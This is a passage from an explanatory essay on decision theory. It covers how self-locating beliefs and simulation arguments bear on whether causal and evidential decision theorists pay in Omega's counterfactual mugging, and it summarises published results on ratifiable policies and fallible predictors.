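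The 2023 post warns that the same two combinations, EDT with SIA and CDT with SSA, are vulnerable to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. An agent that wants to use the simulation argument therefore has to choose its rule for beliefs and its rule for decisions together.

### What CDT can be brought to recommend

Predictors and twins seldom contain exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether suitable self-locating beliefs could still lead a CDT agent to the ex ante optimal policy. In their framework, a policy gives the probability of each act, and parts of the world such as a predictor or a twin are "dependants" whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy according to a dependence function. A policy's ex ante value is its expected utility given that the agent follows it, which is an evidential standard. A CDT agent can settle on a policy if the policy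 is ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it finds no other act with better expected consequences.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable if every dependant is an exact copy and the agent is a thirder. Cooper and colleagues extend this result in three ways.

Some dependants behave as if they had sampled the agent's act a fixed number of times and then reacted to the samples. The agent can treat each sample as a simulation of itself and apply thirding as before. This works if and only if the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients.

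If the function is merely continuous, increasingly detailed simulation models can approximate it. Some sequence of policies that are ratifiable in these models then converges to the set of ex ante optimal policies.

If the function is differentiable, the agent can do without explicit simulations. Under a rule that the paper names Generalised Generalised Thirding, the agent's credence that it is a given dependant also depends on a weight reflecting how strongly that dependant's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. A policy π₀ is then ratifiable exactly when, for every act *a*,

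∂E[*u* | π₀] / ∂π₀(*a*) ≤ 0.

Here E[*u* | π₀] is the ex ante expected utility of the policy, and the derivative is the rate at which it changes as the agent shifts probability towards *a*. The condition is that this derivative is not positive for any act. The best policy always meets it, but other policies can too, because the derivative can also be zero at a local minimum.

One of the paper's examples shows how bad the others can be. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does but has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time. In one version, Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's choices as usually following the majority of three simulations of Dorothea. With six simulations in total, Dorothea thinks it 6/7 likely that she is one of them. She can settle on never cooperating, or on cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 or about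 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy ex ante, and 0.36 is the worst policy available.

Omega's game can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the prize is $100 and the price is $101, so that paying loses 50 cents a game on average. On heads, Omega runs two simulations and awards the prize only if both pay. An agent that expects to pay thinks it has a 2/3 chance of being a simulation. It also expects the other simulation to pay, so its own payment seems worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33, and it keeps paying. An agent that expects to refuse also expects the other simulation to refuse, so its payment alone would not win the prize, and it keeps refusing. Both policies are ratifiable, but only refusing is optimal.

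Nesov's own game does not have this problem. An appendix to the paper covers agents that make several different observations, by applying the result to each observation separately while holding the responses to the others fixed. Here only "tails" calls for an act. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays on hearing it, and suppose that Omega predicts payment with the same probability *p*. The ex ante value is then

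0.5 × 10,000*p* − 0.5 × 100*p* = 4,950*p*.

This rises all the way to *p* = 1, so paying for certain is the only ratifiable policy as well as the optimal one.

The result also covers a fallible Omega. Suppose Omega is right 90 per cent of the time because it simulates the agent on heads and then reverses the answer one time in ten. If the agent is the simulation, paying raises the chance of the reward from 0.1 to 0.9, so with *s* at one half, paying is worth $3,950. Suppose instead that Omega simulates on only 80 per cent of heads and otherwise guesses at random. Thirding then puts *s* at about 0.444, and paying is worth about $4,389. The agent pays in both models, and in both it would stop paying once Omega's accuracy fell to 50.5 per cent. The paper proves that the set of ratifiable policies does not depend on which simulation model the agent uses.

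The proofs assume that the dependence function is continuous and that dependants randomise independently each time they act. An appendix shows that the independence assumption cannot be dropped. Nesov never said how Omega treats agents that toss a coin of their own, but an Omega that rewarded only agents certain to pay would make the function discontinuous. For some discontinuous problems, Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the optimal policy ratifiable. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that taking an act makes that copy more likely to take the same act, and gives no credence to being in situations that have no chance of arising.

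### Prediction without a simulated person

The theorems show that a CDT agent with certain beliefs pays, but not that the agent ought to hold those beliefs. If Omega simulates people, the beliefs have an obvious basis. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even if it doesn't, an agent might still identify with the prediction, on the grounds that identification should depend only on behavioural or functional properties. On that view, something certain to act exactly as the agent does would count as a copy.

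A refuser can object that a "would pay" entry in Omega's notebook matches what the agent does but has no experiences, so an agent that is having experiences has excellent evidence that it isn't a notebook entry. Generalised Generalised Thirding bases the credence on how the prediction varies with the agent's policy, not on the agent's evidence about who it is. A refuser who doesn't already accept that this dependence should guide choice will think the rule assumes its conclusion.

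In *When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026), Neal argues that a predictor could be moderately accurate using present-day statistical methods, but could be nearly perfect only by simulating people's thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a process is organised and not what it is made of, as functionalists hold, someone facing a simulating predictor could not know whether they were the real participant or a simulation. He concludes that CDT rightly recommends taking two boxes against the statistical predictor and one against the simulating one.

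If the same reasoning applies to Omega's game, the simulation argument is strongest when Omega is nearly infallible and fails when Omega is only a good predictor. Suppose Omega used a questionnaire that predicted people's answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. Before the toss, a policy of paying would have an expected value $950 higher than a policy of refusing. But a questionnaire doesn't simulate the agent, so a CDT agent that had heard "tails" would have no chance of being Omega's simulation and would refuse. The agent's choice thus depends on how Omega predicts as well as how accurately, and Neal accepts a similar dependence in Newcomb's problem.

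Even a near-perfect Omega might not need a full copy of the agent. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, especially for very complex agents, and the 2023 post notes that a coarse one would probably give different answers from the original. Doubts about functionalism lower *q* further, because it has to include the chance that a simulation would have experiences like the agent's. But the threshold for *q* is low, so paying can be worthwhile even with a good deal of doubt. If the agent thinks it 20 per cent likely that Omega simulates people in detail, and 20 per cent likely that such simulations are conscious, *q* is 0.04 and paying is still worth about $288.

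The calculation also assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. The $10,000 goes to the real agent, and the simulation may cease to exist once it has answered. Let *c* again be how much the agent would care about a dollar that went to its counterpart. Paying is then worth 10,000*sc* − 100(1 − *s*), so the agent should pay only if *c* is above 0.01 when *s* = ½, or above 0.02 when *s* = ⅓. The simulation argument therefore requires the agent to care a little about its counterpart, as the argument from caring does. That concern is easier to justify here, because if the agent is a simulation, its counterpart exists. But an agent that wants money only for itself has no reason to pay in either role, unless it regards the person it is a simulation of as itself.

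The 2023 post describes how a predictor could exploit this gap. Suppose the agent wants as many paperclips as possible. Omega could test the agent's way of reasoning on a simulated agent that wants staplers. Each could then suspect it was a simulation of the other, and neither would care about the other's reward. The post presents this mainly as a problem for CDT agents.

### When the coin is a mathematical fact

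Both reasons weaken if Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. According to the 2023 post, it is nonsensical to care about what happens in impossible worlds, and if the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which it is even. An agent could instead care about worlds in which Omega made the opposite bet, asking for money if the digit was even and rewarding payers if it was odd. But if some fixed process selects the bet, there may be no such worlds.

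A commenter on the post suggests a less direct connection. An agent that knows the digit is odd has no reason to consider one that knows it is even, since no sane agent could know that. But it may have reason to consider an agent that hasn't worked out the digit, for which both answers are still open. All three agents could then agree on a shared policy. This works only if the informed agent has a reason to give weight to the uninformed one's view, which again raises the question of whether to defer to a less informed standpoint.

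The argument that the agent might be a simulation is somewhat stronger here. Nobody can simulate an impossible world, but Omega can tell a simulated person that the digit is odd when it is even. This deception works if the person doesn't calculate the digit, or if Omega tampers with the calculation. It would not work with the claim that the second prime number is 3, since anyone who can count can check that. An agent that has always known the relevant fact, and can verify it while Omega waits, has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation being deceived about the result.
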